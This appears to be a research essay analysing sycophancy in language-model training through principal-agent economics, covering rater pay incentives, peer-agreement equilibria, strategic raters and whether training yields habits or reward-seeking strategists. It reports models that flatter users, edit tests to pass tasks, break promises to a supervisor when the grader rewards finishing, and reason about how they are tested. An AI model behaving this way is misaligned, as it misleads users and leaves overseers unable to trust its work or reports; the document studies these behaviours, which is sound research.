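A language model's answers can save raters work, even though the model has no money and does not bargain with them. A rater can take just a minute to approve a tidy answer that agrees with the user, while an answer that contradicts the user gives the rater a reason to check who is right. Skipping that check saves the rater time, which is a benefit much like a bribe to stop monitoring. If answers that agree with the user win more comparisons, training makes them more common.

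The payment needed to keep a rater honest therefore depends on the rater's effort, whereas in Tirole's model it depends on what the agent stands to lose. Suppose a check takes six minutes of a rater's time, worth $2, and reveals an error in one answer out of ten. A developer who pays a bounty for each error found has to offer at least $20. The minimum rises to $100 if only one answer in fifty contains an error, or if raters believe errors are that rare because the answers are polished.

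Paying raters for accuracy can work. In Kusterer and Sliwka's experiment, it removed about two thirds of the leniency caused by bonuses. But the experimenters knew each worker's true performance, whereas developers use raters largely because they don't know the quality of every answer.

### How platforms hire, time and check raters

Dias (2026) reports in *Data Work Is Too Secretive. Big Tech Should be Held Accountable* that SOMO, a Dutch research organisation, found at least 30 data-work platforms that supply Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. Pay varies widely. Dias puts the average in Brazil at less than $2 an hour. Outlier, which is owned by Scale AI, advertises up to $180 an hour for American doctors who evaluate AI answers and up to $7.50 for work in Tagalog in the Philippines, according to Infobae's *Las plataformas que entrenan IA contratan a médicos y abogados* (2026).

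Applicants to the better-paid platforms usually start with a video interview with an AI avatar. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* reports that Mercor, one of the largest platforms, claims to accept only 1 to 2 per cent of its applicants. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them", 2026) describes one recruit, Katya, a writer who had lost her work to ChatGPT. She had to install monitoring software, and nobody told her whose model she was training. The project stopped two days after she started. On her next project, she judged chatbot conversations for tone and for how well the chatbot followed instructions. The invitation came on a Sunday evening, 45 minutes before the briefing. She feared that this project would stop too, so she worked until she had to sleep.

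Bianet describes a communications specialist whose client sharply cut the time allowed for each task and withheld pay for tasks that ran over. Under a rule like this, if a task pays $15 and has a 20-minute limit, a rater who takes 22 minutes to check it properly loses the $15. A rater on a plain hourly wage loses nothing by taking longer.

Raters also have reason to fear a bad review. Infobae reports that Outlier's terms allow it to suspend payment during an investigation and to close an account immediately for any reason. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a Communications Workers of America report on data workers in the United States, lists unclear evaluation metrics, time pressure and inadequate training among their problems. In Eastern Eye's *Meta-linked Scale AI faces scrutiny over data scraping by gig workers*, contractors said that software tracked their activity and took screenshots.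 A source familiar with the company said the software was meant to ensure accurate payment.

Some of these claims are disputed. Scale AI and its co-defendants agreed to pay $12.5 million to settle claims over unpaid wages and expenses, while denying that they had broken the law. A separate lawsuit accuses Mercor of deducting hours before paying. The accounts come largely from workers willing to talk to reporters, and none of them measures how the pressure affects the ratings.

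Some developers give raters a language model to work with. In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a paper on building preference data, raters with this help outperformed those who worked alone by six percentage points on one measure and one point on another. The advantage was greatest on objective tasks, where a model with tools can verify facts. The paper also reports strong biases that differed between language models. A rater in a hurry has an obvious reason to paste both answers into a chatbot and copy its verdict, which would record the chatbot's bias as a human judgment.

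### When raters earn money for agreeing

If nobody knows the right choice, a platform can check raters against each other, since careful people tend to agree. But two raters can also agree by following the same shortcut.

Suppose each rater earns $1 for every comparison in which they match another rater. Careful checking always finds the better answer and costs the rater $c$. A surface cue, such as which answer agrees with the user, costs nothing to follow and is right 80 per cent of the time. One rater's earnings per comparison are then:

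| | Other rater checks | Other rater follows the cue |
|---|---|---|
| **Check** | $1 − c$ | $0.80 − c$ |
| **Follow the cue** | $0.80$ | $1$ |

If the other rater follows the cue, a rater who checks pays for the check and fails to match one time in five. Following the cue is therefore always an equilibrium, since neither rater can gain by switching alone. Careful checking is an equilibrium only if $1 − c$ is at least 0.80, so a check can cost at most $0.20.

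Even then, both raters earn more by following the cue. They don't have to arrange it, because the cue is in the answers that both of them read. In a large pool where a share $m$ of the other raters check, checking pays only if

$$m \ge \frac{1}{2} + \frac{c}{0.4}$$

If checking costs 10 cents, it is worthwhile for a rater only when at least three quarters of the other raters are already checking. Raising the reward for a match makes checking easier to sustain, but following the cue remains an equilibrium however high the reward.

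The developer can break the pattern by mixing in comparisons that an expert has already judged and paying raters for matching the expert on those. When a check costs 10 cents and all other raters follow the cue, more than 75 per cent of the comparisons would have to be expert-judged if the developer chose them at random. If the developer chose only comparisons in which the cue is wrong, more than 25 per cent would be enough, provided that raters couldn't recognise them.

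Vague instructions make shortcuts more tempting. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) quotes Anthropic as saying it largely let crowdworkers use their own intuitions about what is helpful or harmful. This lets raters report what they really think. But if their pay depended on agreeing with each other, they would have to guess each other's intuitions, and the easiest basis for that guess would be a visible feature of the answer.

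**From the cue to the reward model.** The cue misleads when the user is wrong and one of the answers says so. Suppose that on such prompts every rater picks the answer they did not intend 5 per cent of the time. Careful raters then choose the correction in 95 per cent of comparisons, and cue-followers choose the agreeing answer equally often. A reward model fitted to the cue-followers' choices scores the agreeing answer 2.9 higher than the correction. If the base policy agrees with mistaken users 20 per cent of the time, training with that reward model at β = 1 raises the rate to 83 per cent. Training on the careful raters' choices lowers it to about 1 per cent.

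Any two careful raters would agree on about 90 per cent of comparisons, and so would any two cue-followers. A developer who measured quality by agreement would score the two groups equally. The sycophancy comes entirely from the pay scheme, because nobody in this example likes being agreed with or believes the user's mistake.

### Catching careless raters

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, study a simpler kind of bad rater, who judges a share η of comparisons carefully and flips a coin on the rest. The company can have an expert redo some of the comparisons, or it can show the rater some of them twice and see whether the choices match. The chances of a match are

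$$P(\text{matches expert}) = \frac{1+\bar c\,\eta}{2}, \qquad P(\text{matches own choice}) = \frac{1+(1-\delta)\,\eta}{2}$$

Here $\bar c$ is large when the rater and the expert both have strong preferences in the same direction, and δ is small when a careful rater judges the same pair consistently.

Many comparisons are close calls. Suppose that careful raters and experts each choose the first answer 60 per cent of the time, so that $\bar c$ is 0.04. A fully careful rater then matches the expert 52 per cent of the time and a coin-flipper 50 per cent, so checking answers against the expert's barely distinguishes the two. If δ is 0.02, a careful rater repeats an earlier choice 99 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for the coin-flipper.

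In three of the four preference datasets that Liu and colleagues examined, even an ideal test would need 100 to 500 inspected comparisons per rater to keep its errors reasonably low. They point out that if a rater handles 1,000 pairs a week, the company might as well hire the experts to do the rating. The fourth dataset needed far fewer inspections because most of its pairs had a clear winner.

Liu and colleagues then ask how to turn the results into pay. A company could pay a fixed bonus for passing a threshold, or pay in proportion to the share of consistent choices. Both schemes fall short of what the company could achieve if it saw the rater's care directly. Based on the rates they derive for large samples, raising the number of inspected comparisons from 100 to 400 reduces the shortfall to about a quarter of its original size under proportional pay and to about 44 per cent under the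 bonus. These rates assume that raters dislike risk. If they don't, proportional pay has no shortfall.

Checking raters against themselves works well on coin-flippers, but a shared shortcut defeats it. Take questions with a definite answer that experts and careful raters always find, and a cue that is right 80 per cent of the time:

| Rater | Matches own earlier choice | Matches a similar rater | Matches the expert |
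|---|---|---|---|
| Checks carefully | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Flips a coin | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Follows the cue | 100% | 100% | 80% |

A rater who copies a chatbot's verdicts would look like the cue-follower if the chatbot gave the same verdict each time. Only the expert's check exposes either. That check is also cheaper here than Liu and colleagues' figures suggest, because these questions have clear answers.

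How raters are careless also matters for training. Raters who choose at random weaken the rewards for both agreement and accuracy, as centrality bias does, but raters who follow a shared cue strengthen the reward for agreement at the expense of accuracy. Self-consistency checks may therefore remove the random raters, who do less harm, and keep the ones who follow the cue.

### Raters who want to steer the model

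Some raters may care more about the finished model than about their pay. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies people who misreport their preferences to move the policy toward what they want.

One of their examples has two raters and two answers that differ in two traits, which we can call brevity and warmth. The first rater values only brevity, and the second values only warmth. Answer A scores 0.5 on both traits, while answer B scores 0.75 on brevity and 0 on warmth. If both raters are honest, the method selects A, which has a total value of 1 against 0.75 for B. If the first rater instead pretends to dislike warmth as much as he likes brevity, the reported totals become 0.5 for A and 0.75 for B, so the method selects B. His value then rises from 0.5 to 0.75, while the second rater's falls from 0.5 to 0.

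Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that in the worst case, a single strategic rater can make the policy from one existing method almost arbitrarily bad. A strategyproof method prevents such manipulation because no rater can ever gain by misreporting, whatever the others do. But with $k$ raters, any strategyproof method can end up with only $1/k$ of the best achievable average satisfaction. The proof relies on a classic voting result that a strategyproof method must either follow one fixed rater or choose between two fixed alternatives, and both can lead to this loss.

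Their remedy is to estimate each rater's preferences separately and take the median for each trait. If five raters value warmth at 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, both the average and the median are 3. If the fifth rater claims 50 instead, the average rises to 12 but the median stays at 3. The method also allows for uncertainty by judging each policy on the least favourable plausible estimates.

It avoids the $1/k$ limit by assuming that the policy can adjust each trait independently, which is impossible when the only choice is between A and B. Under that assumption, a rater's possible gain from lying shrinks as the number of comparisons grows. The policy approaches the best one as both raters and comparisons increase, but when the number of raters doubles, each rater must make about four times as many comparisons to keep one part of the error bound constant.

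These theorems don't show how many raters actually try this. Someone like Katya, who doesn't know which company's model she is training and may lose the project tomorrow, has little to gain from steering it. A user who rates answers for free on a public platform might have more interest in the outcome. The median protects against a few extreme reports from either group, but not when most raters follow the same cue, because the median rater is then following it too.

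### When AI systems do the rating

Developers increasingly have language models make comparisons. *Skywork-Reward-V2* reports that language models are more efficient and reliable on mathematics and coding than human annotators, who may not be experts in every type of problem. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* treats reward models and language models as annotators and compares their preferences with people's.

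An AI rater draws no wage and loses nothing when a task runs over. A check still costs money, because the model has to generate more text or run a tool, but the developer both pays for it and benefits from it. Using AI raters therefore largely removes the conflict at the centre of the three-tier view, but it also removes much of the value of a second opinion, because copies of one model can make the same mistakes. If five people each make independent mistakes on 20 per cent of comparisons, a majority vote is wrong on about 6 per cent. If five copies of one model all fail on the same 20 per cent, the majority vote is still wrong on 20 per cent, and tests of consistency and agreement don't detect the errors.

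A model that learns to judge from hurried raters' choices will also learn their shortcuts. Developers can rely less on those choices by having people write the standards instead of choosing the better answers. 凤凰网 describes AI companies paying billions of dollars for professionals to define good work in fields that have no objective test. In Katya's first project, several hundred people wrote prompts and ideal answers, then listed in detail what made each answer ideal. Other workers then reviewed the results.

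The people who write criteria for AI raters work under the same kind of contract as human raters, so they too may prefer whatever a reviewer will pass quickly. Their haste could do more damage than a rater's, which spoils one comparison at a time, because a criterion such as "acknowledges the user's point of view" would raise the score of every agreeable answer that an AI rater marked against it.

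## The selection view: training shapes behaviour without a strategist

A rater who skips a check to finish on time has a motive, and so does an engineer who slants a forecast towards the supervisor's opinion. A language model may not need a motive to flatter its users. On the selection view, flattery spreads because flattering answers score well and the developer's training procedure favours high-scoring answers. The model doesn't have to want a high score or know that anyone is scoring it.

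Best-of-N selection is the clearest example because it never changes the model. Suppose 20 per cent of a model's answers flatter the user, and the reward model scores every flattering answer above every frank one. If the developer draws ten answers and shows the user the highest-scoring one, the user sees flattery 89 per cent of the time. Shapira and colleagues show that this kind of selection amplifies traits that are unusually common among the highest-scoring answers, much as training does. All of the extra flattery comes from the choice among answers, so explaining it doesn't require a motive in the model.

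### What an update does

Training does change the model, but each step is just as mechanical. In policy-gradient algorithms, a common family of methods, an update makes answers with above-average scores more likely and the others less likely. Take a policy that chooses between a flattering answer and a frank one. Let $p$ be the probability of flattery and Δ its extra reward. With a step size of 1, the average update raises the log-odds of flattery by

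$$p\,(1-p)\,\Delta$$

If raters prefer flattery 60 per cent of the time, Δ is 0.41. Ignoring the penalty for departing from the base policy, flattery then rises from 20 to 50 per cent in about 16 updates. Reaching 50 per cent takes about 265 updates from a starting rate of 1 per cent and about 24,400 from 1 in 10,000, and a policy that starts at zero never gets there. The formula depends on how often the policy flatters and how much reward flattery gets, so a belief about the rater or a desire for reward would not change the result.

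Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, uses this mechanism to argue that training of this kind generally won't produce a reward optimiser, defined as an agent that reliably prefers reward without the completed task to the completed task without reward. For example, a person might press a button to reward a robot each time it puts rubbish in a bin. The updates strengthen whatever led the robot to do this, such as recognising rubbish and grabbing it. The robot may later learn what the button does, but training has never strengthened any tendency to seek it. A robot that cares about tidying would even have a reason not to press the button, since doing so could train it to stop tidying.

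Turner argues that selecting for high reward need not produce agents that want reward, just as evolution selected for organisms that passed on their genes without producing organisms whose goal is to pass on genes. Selection for reward also selects, just as strongly, for everything that always accompanies it. If an agent earns reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training selects equally for reaching red objects. Similarly, one policy might agree whenever the user sounds confident, while another works out what the rater would like to read. If both give the same answers, they earn the same reward, so training doesn't favour the second.

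### Behaving as if there were a plan

The economist Armen Alchian made a similar argument about firms in 1950, when economists were debating whether managers calculate the most profitable course of action. Alchian thought this mattered less than it seemed, because firms that happen to make a profit survive and the others close. He imagined travellers leaving Chicago on roads picked at random, only one of which has petrol stations. Someone who knows which road has them can predict where people will still be driving, though none of the travellers chose that road for its petrol.

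Economists use this argument to justify treating firms *as if* they maximised profit. By the same reasoning, a model of a scheming worker might predict a policy's behaviour even if the policy, like those travellers, doesn't scheme. The formulas in the influence view already show this, since a policy shifts towards agreement by βk, just as a worker who reasons everything out chooses influence bk.

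The defence needs enough variation, because selection can only favour the best of what somebody tries. If none of the travellers takes the road with petrol, they all run out. Textbooks contain proofs that some learning algorithms find the policy with the highest possible reward. Turner objects that these proofs depend on exploration that no real agent could carry out, since an agent that tried every action at least once would soon destroy itself.

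The evaluator's preferences also have to stay fairly stable. Suppose raters favour flattery by 0.41 in half the training rounds and disfavour it by the same amount in the other half. The updates then roughly cancel, and flattery stays near 20 per cent. A strategist who knew which raters were on duty would flatter those who favour it and be frank with the others.

Finally, selection needs many trials, and training provides far more of them than an office does. An employee appraised once a year would take 16 years to go through just the 16 updates in the example. Employees who flatter successfully have usually thought about it or copied a colleague, so economists can reasonably model them as strategists.

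Even when all three conditions hold, selection produces behaviour like a strategist's only in the kinds of situations that training covered. A habit may not adapt to a new situation the way a plan can.

### Which assumptions carry over

Principal-agent models usually assume that the worker prefers more pay to less. A policy does not receive its reward, which is a number that sets the size and direction of an update, and it need never have access to that number. Training makes behaviour with a higher reward more common, and this effect takes the place of the worker's preference. The effect holds on the prompts used in training, but there is no guarantee that it holds on others.

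The worker's cost of effort corresponds to the penalty for leaving the base policy, with the difference that the penalty charges for being unusual and not for labour. If a trait appears in a share $p$ of the base policy's answers, the cheapest policy that always shows it incurs a penalty of

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\ln\frac{1}{p}$$

If the base policy is frank 80 per cent of the time, constant frankness incurs a penalty of 0.22/β and constant flattery a penalty of 1.61/β. If the base policy flatters 80 per cent of the time, the two penalties swap. In the signal-jamming model, by contrast, honesty doesn't take the worker more effort after years of flattery.

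The economists' models also assume that the worker has beliefs about the evaluator. A policy can learn to follow the opinion in a prompt without representing that somebody will judge the answer. Some language models do seem to represent this, so the assumption holds for only some policies.

The worker in the signal-jamming model chooses the same amount of influence whether or not the evaluator discounts it, so a policy without foresight ends up with the same amount.

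Foresight matters more when the evaluator makes promises. In Milgrom and Roberts's model, workers polish their credentials because they foresee that the firm will break its promise to ignore credentials. If the developer changes the criteria between rounds, a policy shaped only by past updates won't have prepared for the new reward model. The developer would lose this advantage if the policy knew it was in training and acted to influence its own updates.

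Workers can also quit, as a third of Houston's managers did after Tenneco bought the company, whereas a policy can't. It can refuse a request, but the reward model scores the refusal like any other output. The parts of the economic theory about keeping people in their jobs, such as the extra pay that Tirole's supervisor wants for accepting risk, therefore apply to paid raters and not to the policy.

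### Why training might produce a strategist after all

Unlike Turner's robot, which starts with no knowledge of buttons, a language model has already been trained on a great deal of text about tests, examiners and reward before reinforcement learning begins. Some of its reasoning may therefore concern reward from the start, and updates can strengthen that reasoning. The 2022 essay mentions this possibility but doesn't analyse it. Turner has since accepted that it makes reward-seeking more likely, but still doesn't expect ordinary training to produce a reward optimiser.

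The essay also concedes that when training covers many kinds of task, thinking about reward may earn reward in all of them, while a trick for solving mazes earns it only in mazes. Turner adds that such training selects just as strongly for simply doing the tasks.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, put more weight on the first half of this point. They expect longer training to make models more likely to track the grader, the automated process that scores their outputs, because doing so works under almost any scoring rule. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that it represents its grader and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. Their definition covers models that seek approval for its own sake and models that seek it as a means to something else, such as avoiding modification, a distinction they draw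 from earlier work by Joe Carlsmith, among others.

This condition is weaker than Turner's. A model could count as reward-seeking because it writes whatever code it thinks the grader likes, yet never choose reward over finishing a task. The two positions therefore conflict less than their titles suggest, but even the weaker sense of reward-seeking is enough to make the model the kind of strategist economists describe.

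The argument from varied tasks seems stronger for programming than for conversation. Each programming task has its own tests, and a trick that passes one set may fail the next, so it helps to work out what the grader checks. But if people who rate chat answers mostly share a taste for praise, a model can satisfy them by habitually giving praise, without working out what they want. Højmark and colleagues allow for this difference, suggesting that a model may rely on rules of thumb about user satisfaction in ordinary chat and reason explicitly about graders in tasks that resemble its training.

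There is direct evidence of such reasoning. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026), a post that OpenAI also published, describes models that reason elaborately about how they are being tested and rewarded. A model may correctly recognise a test of its alignment but wrongly conclude that the test rewards following every instruction, however dangerous. In *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward*, a model came to favour hints about reward over direct instructions over the course of reinforcement learning. A model's written reasoning doesn't always explain what it then does, so such reasoning alone can't establish whether the behaviour is strategic.

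### Telling a habit from a plan

Both views predict that flattery will increase when raters favour it, so an increase during training isn't evidence for one over the other. Their predictions differ when circumstances change.

| Change | A habit left by selection | A strategist who wants approval |
|---|---|---|
| The model learns that raters now penalise flattery, but gets no further training | Flattery continues | Flattery stops |
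| The model believes that nobody will score the answer | Flattery continues | There is no reason to flatter |
| Raters see through the usual tactics, but an untried one would work | Nothing changes until the new tactic turns up by chance | The model may devise the new tactic |

The first prediction is hard to test by telling a model in the prompt that raters now dislike flattery, because the model may treat this as a request to be frank and comply just to be helpful. Højmark and colleagues ran into a related problem when they gave models beliefs about what one party wanted. The models inferred that other parties wanted the same thing, so a change in behaviour didn't show which party they were trying to please.

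They solved this by training two copies of a model on invented documents, such as memos, news articles and academic papers. In the first copy's documents, the grader preferred one style of code and the company's leadership preferred the opposite. The second copy's documents reversed these preferences. The documents described what each party preferred but never how a model behaved, so the copies had no example to imitate. If each copy writes code in the style its grader prefers, the model is responding to the grader.

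They applied this to snapshots from a capabilities-focused training run of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 that included no safety training. In one task, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and can then finish the job only by breaking the promise. The documents described a grader that rewarded either finishing the task or honesty, and the leadership always preferred the other. When the grader rewarded finishing the task, an early snapshot broke the promise 40 per cent of the time and a late one 87 per cent. When it rewarded honesty, the figures were 24 and 9 per cent.

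Højmark and colleagues found that sensitivity to the grader's taste in neutral matters of coding style rose over the run, on average across 14 evaluations. Conflicts that didn't involve the grader, such as those between users and the leadership, showed much less change. This is evidence against the explanation that a late snapshot simply absorbs documents better. It isn't decisive, because a model that was indifferent between users and the leadership would show no gap however well it had learned what each wanted.

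A second result is harder to explain by narrow habits. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that learned to pass programming tasks by editing the tests. Højmark and colleagues compared how far the original and the cheating version shifted towards the grader's preferred way of writing lists. The average shift was 33 percentage points in the original and 86 in the cheating version. A model that had learned only to edit tests would not be expected to shift further towards a grader's preferred list style. In the same comparison for another model, Kimi K2.5, the shift rose from 2 points to 15.

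These results count against the strongest version of the selection view, in which the policy never represents its evaluator. They don't show that either model is a reward optimiser in Turner's sense, because breaking the promise was also the way to finish the task. They also don't concern flattery. Most of the tasks were short programming problems, and the evidence that training increased reward-seeking comes from a single run.

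The method also had trouble with users, who matter most for sycophancy. Højmark and colleagues deliberately trained one model to please users, yet it slightly favoured the grader over users in three of four evaluations. They attribute this to weak training rather than the measurement, and the model did favour users more than the original model had.

### When selection widens what the policy tries

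The third prediction in the table, about untried tactics, becomes harder to test after long training. A language model gives almost any text some tiny probability, so whether the base policy "already samples" a tactic is a matter of degree. Suppose a tactic takes five steps, and the base policy takes each with a probability of 0.1, independently of the others. The whole tactic then appears about once in 100,000 attempts. If each step also earns a little reward on its own, and training raises its probability to 0.6, the tactic appears in about 8 per cent of attempts. A developer who had read a thousand of the base policy's answers would almost certainly not have seen the tactic there, and might conclude that the model had invented it.

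The comparison should therefore use as many samples from the base policy as possible. If the tactic turns up among them, selection is enough to explain why it became common. If it doesn't, training could still have assembled it from parts.

Models that reason at length before answering complicate this further. A model's reasoning might occasionally include working out who will judge the answer and what that judge would like. If the resulting answers score well, training updates will make this reasoning more common, as they would any other habit. Selection will then have produced a strategist, much as unplanned evolution produced animals that plan. The economists' assumptions about beliefs would be literally true of that model, even though training was not intended to make them true.

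Giving the model information about its evaluator is still a better test than novelty, provided that the information is unfamiliar from training. If training prompts reveal which of several groups of raters will judge the answer, a policy can learn a separate habit for each group and switch between them without any plan. An experimenter therefore has to give the evaluator a preference that training never linked to it. A grader that insists on single quotation marks would probably work, but a user who asks for brutal honesty probably wouldn't, because the model is likely to have met that request many times in training.

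## When rater-directed behaviour should peak, and when it does

Researchers can test each theory of rater-directed behaviour by checking whether the behaviour is more common in the circumstances where the theory predicts more of it. They can do this without first settling whether a language model has a plan.

| Circumstance | Prediction | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Users' approval counts for more in training | More sycophancy | Supported, by a single case |
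| Optimisation continues for longer | More sycophancy where the reward favours agreement, less elsewhere | Supported for best-of-N selection, mixed for full training |
| The evaluator still knows little about the agent | Most influence early on | Untested for language models |
| The base policy is undecided between agreeing and correcting | The largest increase from training | Partly supported; contradicted in some conversations |
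| Raters can judge style but not substance | More sycophancy | Supported |
| The user states an opinion | More sycophancy | Supported, though studies probably overstate it |
| The user claims expertise | Little effect on an agent that only wants to match the user | Supported by one study; evidence on other speakers is mixed |

### A change in the stakes

In the signal-jamming model, a worker's influence grows in proportion to the pay for looking good. In training, the nearest equivalent to that pay is the optimisation pressure multiplied by the weight the developer gives to raters' approval. OpenAI changed that weight in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. It finished the rollout on 25 April and began reversing it three days later, because the model had become noticeably more sycophantic. Besides flattering users, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger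 and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI first attributed the model's sycophancy to too much attention to short-term feedback, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Its longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), says the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change in the update had looked beneficial when tested alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check".

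For example, suppose the primary signal scores correcting a mistaken user 0.6 higher than agreeing, while thumbs ratings score agreeing 0.9 higher. The base policy agrees 20 per cent of the time, and β is 5. With the primary signal alone, training lowers agreement to 1 per cent. If thumbs ratings make up a quarter of the reward, agreement is still only 8 per cent, but if they make up half, it is 35 per cent. Two changes that each shift a quarter of the weight to thumbs ratings would therefore look harmless separately, even though together they raise agreement above the base policy's rate.

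The update fits the prediction but is a weak test of it. OpenAI also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, and says memory makes sycophancy worse in some cases. It had no evaluation that tracked sycophancy before the launch, and neither account quantifies the increase. The few users who tried the new model beforehand seemed to like it, which isn't surprising if users' approval helped train it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway.

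*This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026), a study of 106 language models, cites a document about the rollback. That document also describes a later reward signal aimed at sycophancy. Measurements from before and after that change would test the same prediction in the other direction.

### Growth under optimisation

With a fixed reward model, more optimisation should raise agreement on prompts where agreeing answers score higher on average, and lower it on the rest. Shapira and colleagues tested this with their prompts from mistaken users. For each prompt, they had a model write 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it. They then compared the two groups' average scores to identify the prompts on which the reward favoured agreement, which were about 30 to 40 per cent of the total.

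They then drew N answers to each prompt from a different model, without telling it which side to take, and kept the answer with the highest score. As N grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts where the reward model scored agreement higher and fell on the others. This is partly expected, since choosing the highest score tends to select agreement when the reward model scores it higher. The more informative result is that scores for answers written to take an assigned side predicted how sycophancy changed in answers that another model wrote without one.

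Shapira and colleagues also found that a model was more sycophantic overall after reinforcement learning than before it. This can happen even if the reward favours correction on most prompts, because a low rate of agreement has more room to rise than to fall. Suppose the base policy agrees 10 per cent of the time on every prompt. Training at βΔ = 2 raises this to 45 per cent on the 35 per cent of prompts where the reward favours agreement. If the reward favours correction just as strongly on the other prompts, agreement on those falls to about 1 per cent, and the overall rate still rises from 10 to 17 per cent.

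Older results from Sharma and colleagues were mixed. They sampled up to 32 answers from a version of Claude 1.3 and selected the best with the reward model that Anthropic used to train Claude 2. As the number of samples increased, the selected answers were less likely to follow a user's suggested answer or repeat a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. During Claude 2's reinforcement learning, however, the model became more likely to repeat such mistakes and to praise a text more when the user liked it. The same reward model thus moved one kind of sycophancy in opposite directions, depending on the starting model, the training prompts or the method of optimisation.

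Sharma and colleagues noticed that sycophancy was already present when reinforcement learning began. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) followed this up in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, using three open models whose developers had released a copy from each stage of training. One benchmark measured how often a model abandoned a correct answer when the user argued with it. A second measured how often it shared the user's opinion, with 50 per cent being neutral. A third measured social sycophancy in personal advice, such as validating users' feelings or avoiding direct guidance.

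| Sycophancy (%) | Model | Base | After example answers | After preference training | Released |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abandons a correct answer | SmolLM3 | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| | OLMo 3 | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| | Tülu 3 | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Shares the user's opinion | SmolLM3 | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| | OLMo 3 | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| | Tülu 3 | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
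| Social sycophancy | SmolLM3 | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| | OLMo 3 | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| | Tülu 3 | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. The largest increase after training on example answers came in OLMo 3's final stage, when agreement with users' opinions rose by 11.7 points. The reward in that stage came from automatic checks of the answers, so raters' tastes can't have caused the rise directly.

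These results are consistent with Shapira and colleagues' theory, which predicts a rise only where the reward favours agreement, but they count against the idea that sycophancy grows with every round of preference training. Judging by the models' internal activations, the preferred answers in the training data tended to be more sycophantic than the rejected ones in all three families. If that measure is a good guide to the reward, more of the nine scores should have risen.

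Raters may still have had an indirect influence, because other companies' models wrote many of the example answers, and those models had been through preference training themselves. Yang and colleagues say they can't rule this out. All three models are also fairly small, with 3 to 8 billion parameters.

Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) found a similar split between training recipes in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*. When a model answered correctly, they replied, "I don't think that's right." In the OLMo 2 family, each training stage after the base model made the models more likely to give up their correct answers. Tülu 3 was most likely to do so after training on example answers, and became less likely to after preference training.

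### Why careers follow a different curve

Holmstrom (1999) argues in *Managerial Incentive Problems* that workers' efforts to impress should peak early. In this model of career concerns, nobody knows a worker's ability at first, and employers learn about it by watching performance. No contract ties pay to output, but each year's wage depends on what employers expect, so good results today raise later wages. This gives workers a reason to influence what employers learn.

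Take a ten-year career in which ability and each year's luck both have a variance of 1. An employer who starts with one unit of prior knowledge and adds one observation a year gives each past result a weight of 1/2 in year 2, 1/3 in year 3, and so on. One extra unit of apparent performance in year $t$ of a career of $T$ years therefore raises later wages by a total of

$$\frac{1}{t+1}+\frac{1}{t+2}+\dots+\frac{1}{T}$$

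If influence lowers the worker's utility by $a^2/2$, as in the signal-jamming model, the worker's best choice of $a$ equals this sum. It is 1.93 in the first year, 0.65 in the fifth, 0.10 in the ninth and zero in the last. It falls because employers become harder to impress as they learn more, and because the worker has fewer years left to benefit. *Corrigendum to "Managerial Incentive Problems"* (Heinsalu, 2018) corrects some of the mathematics in Holmstrom's paper but leaves the results qualitatively unchanged.

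In Holmstrom's model, the effort is real work, which an employer may welcome. The same calculation applies to anything else that makes the worker look better.

A fixed reward model, by contrast, doesn't become harder to impress. Where it favours agreement, flattery should therefore keep growing during training.

In Yang and colleagues' figures, much of the sycophancy appears before preference training. Career concerns can't explain this apparent early peak, because no evaluator was forming an opinion of the models at that stage.

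The theory might apply better to a user who forms an opinion of an assistant over hundreds of conversations. In its first account of the GPT-4o update, OpenAI said it would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. A policy trained that way might learn to flatter new users more than long-standing ones, if it could tell them apart. A researcher could test this by training a policy with raters who remember its earlier answers, then comparing its first conversations with each rater to its later ones.

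### A peak in the model's own uncertainty

Training should also change some prompts more than others. If agreeing answers earn a constant extra reward Δ, training multiplies the odds of agreement by $e^{\beta\Delta}$. In log-odds, this is a step of the same length, βΔ, from any starting point. Such a step changes a probability most around 50 per cent, so the increase is largest when the step begins half its length below 50 per cent and ends half its length above. The log-odds of that starting point are therefore −βΔ/2, which corresponds to a base agreement rate of

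$$p^* = \frac{1}{1+e^{\beta\Delta/2}}$$

Setting the derivative of the increase with respect to the base rate to zero gives the same answer.

| βΔ | Base rate with the largest increase | Rate after training | Increase, in points | Increase from a 5% base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 49% | 51% | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 38% | 62% | 24 | 8 |
| 2 | 27% | 73% | 46 | 23 |
| 5 | 8% | 92% | 85 | 84 |

Training has the most effect on prompts where the base policy is undecided when pressure is light, and on prompts where it nearly always corrected the user when pressure is heavy. If the reward favours correction instead, the pattern reverses, and agreement with the user falls most on prompts where the base policy agreed more than half the time.

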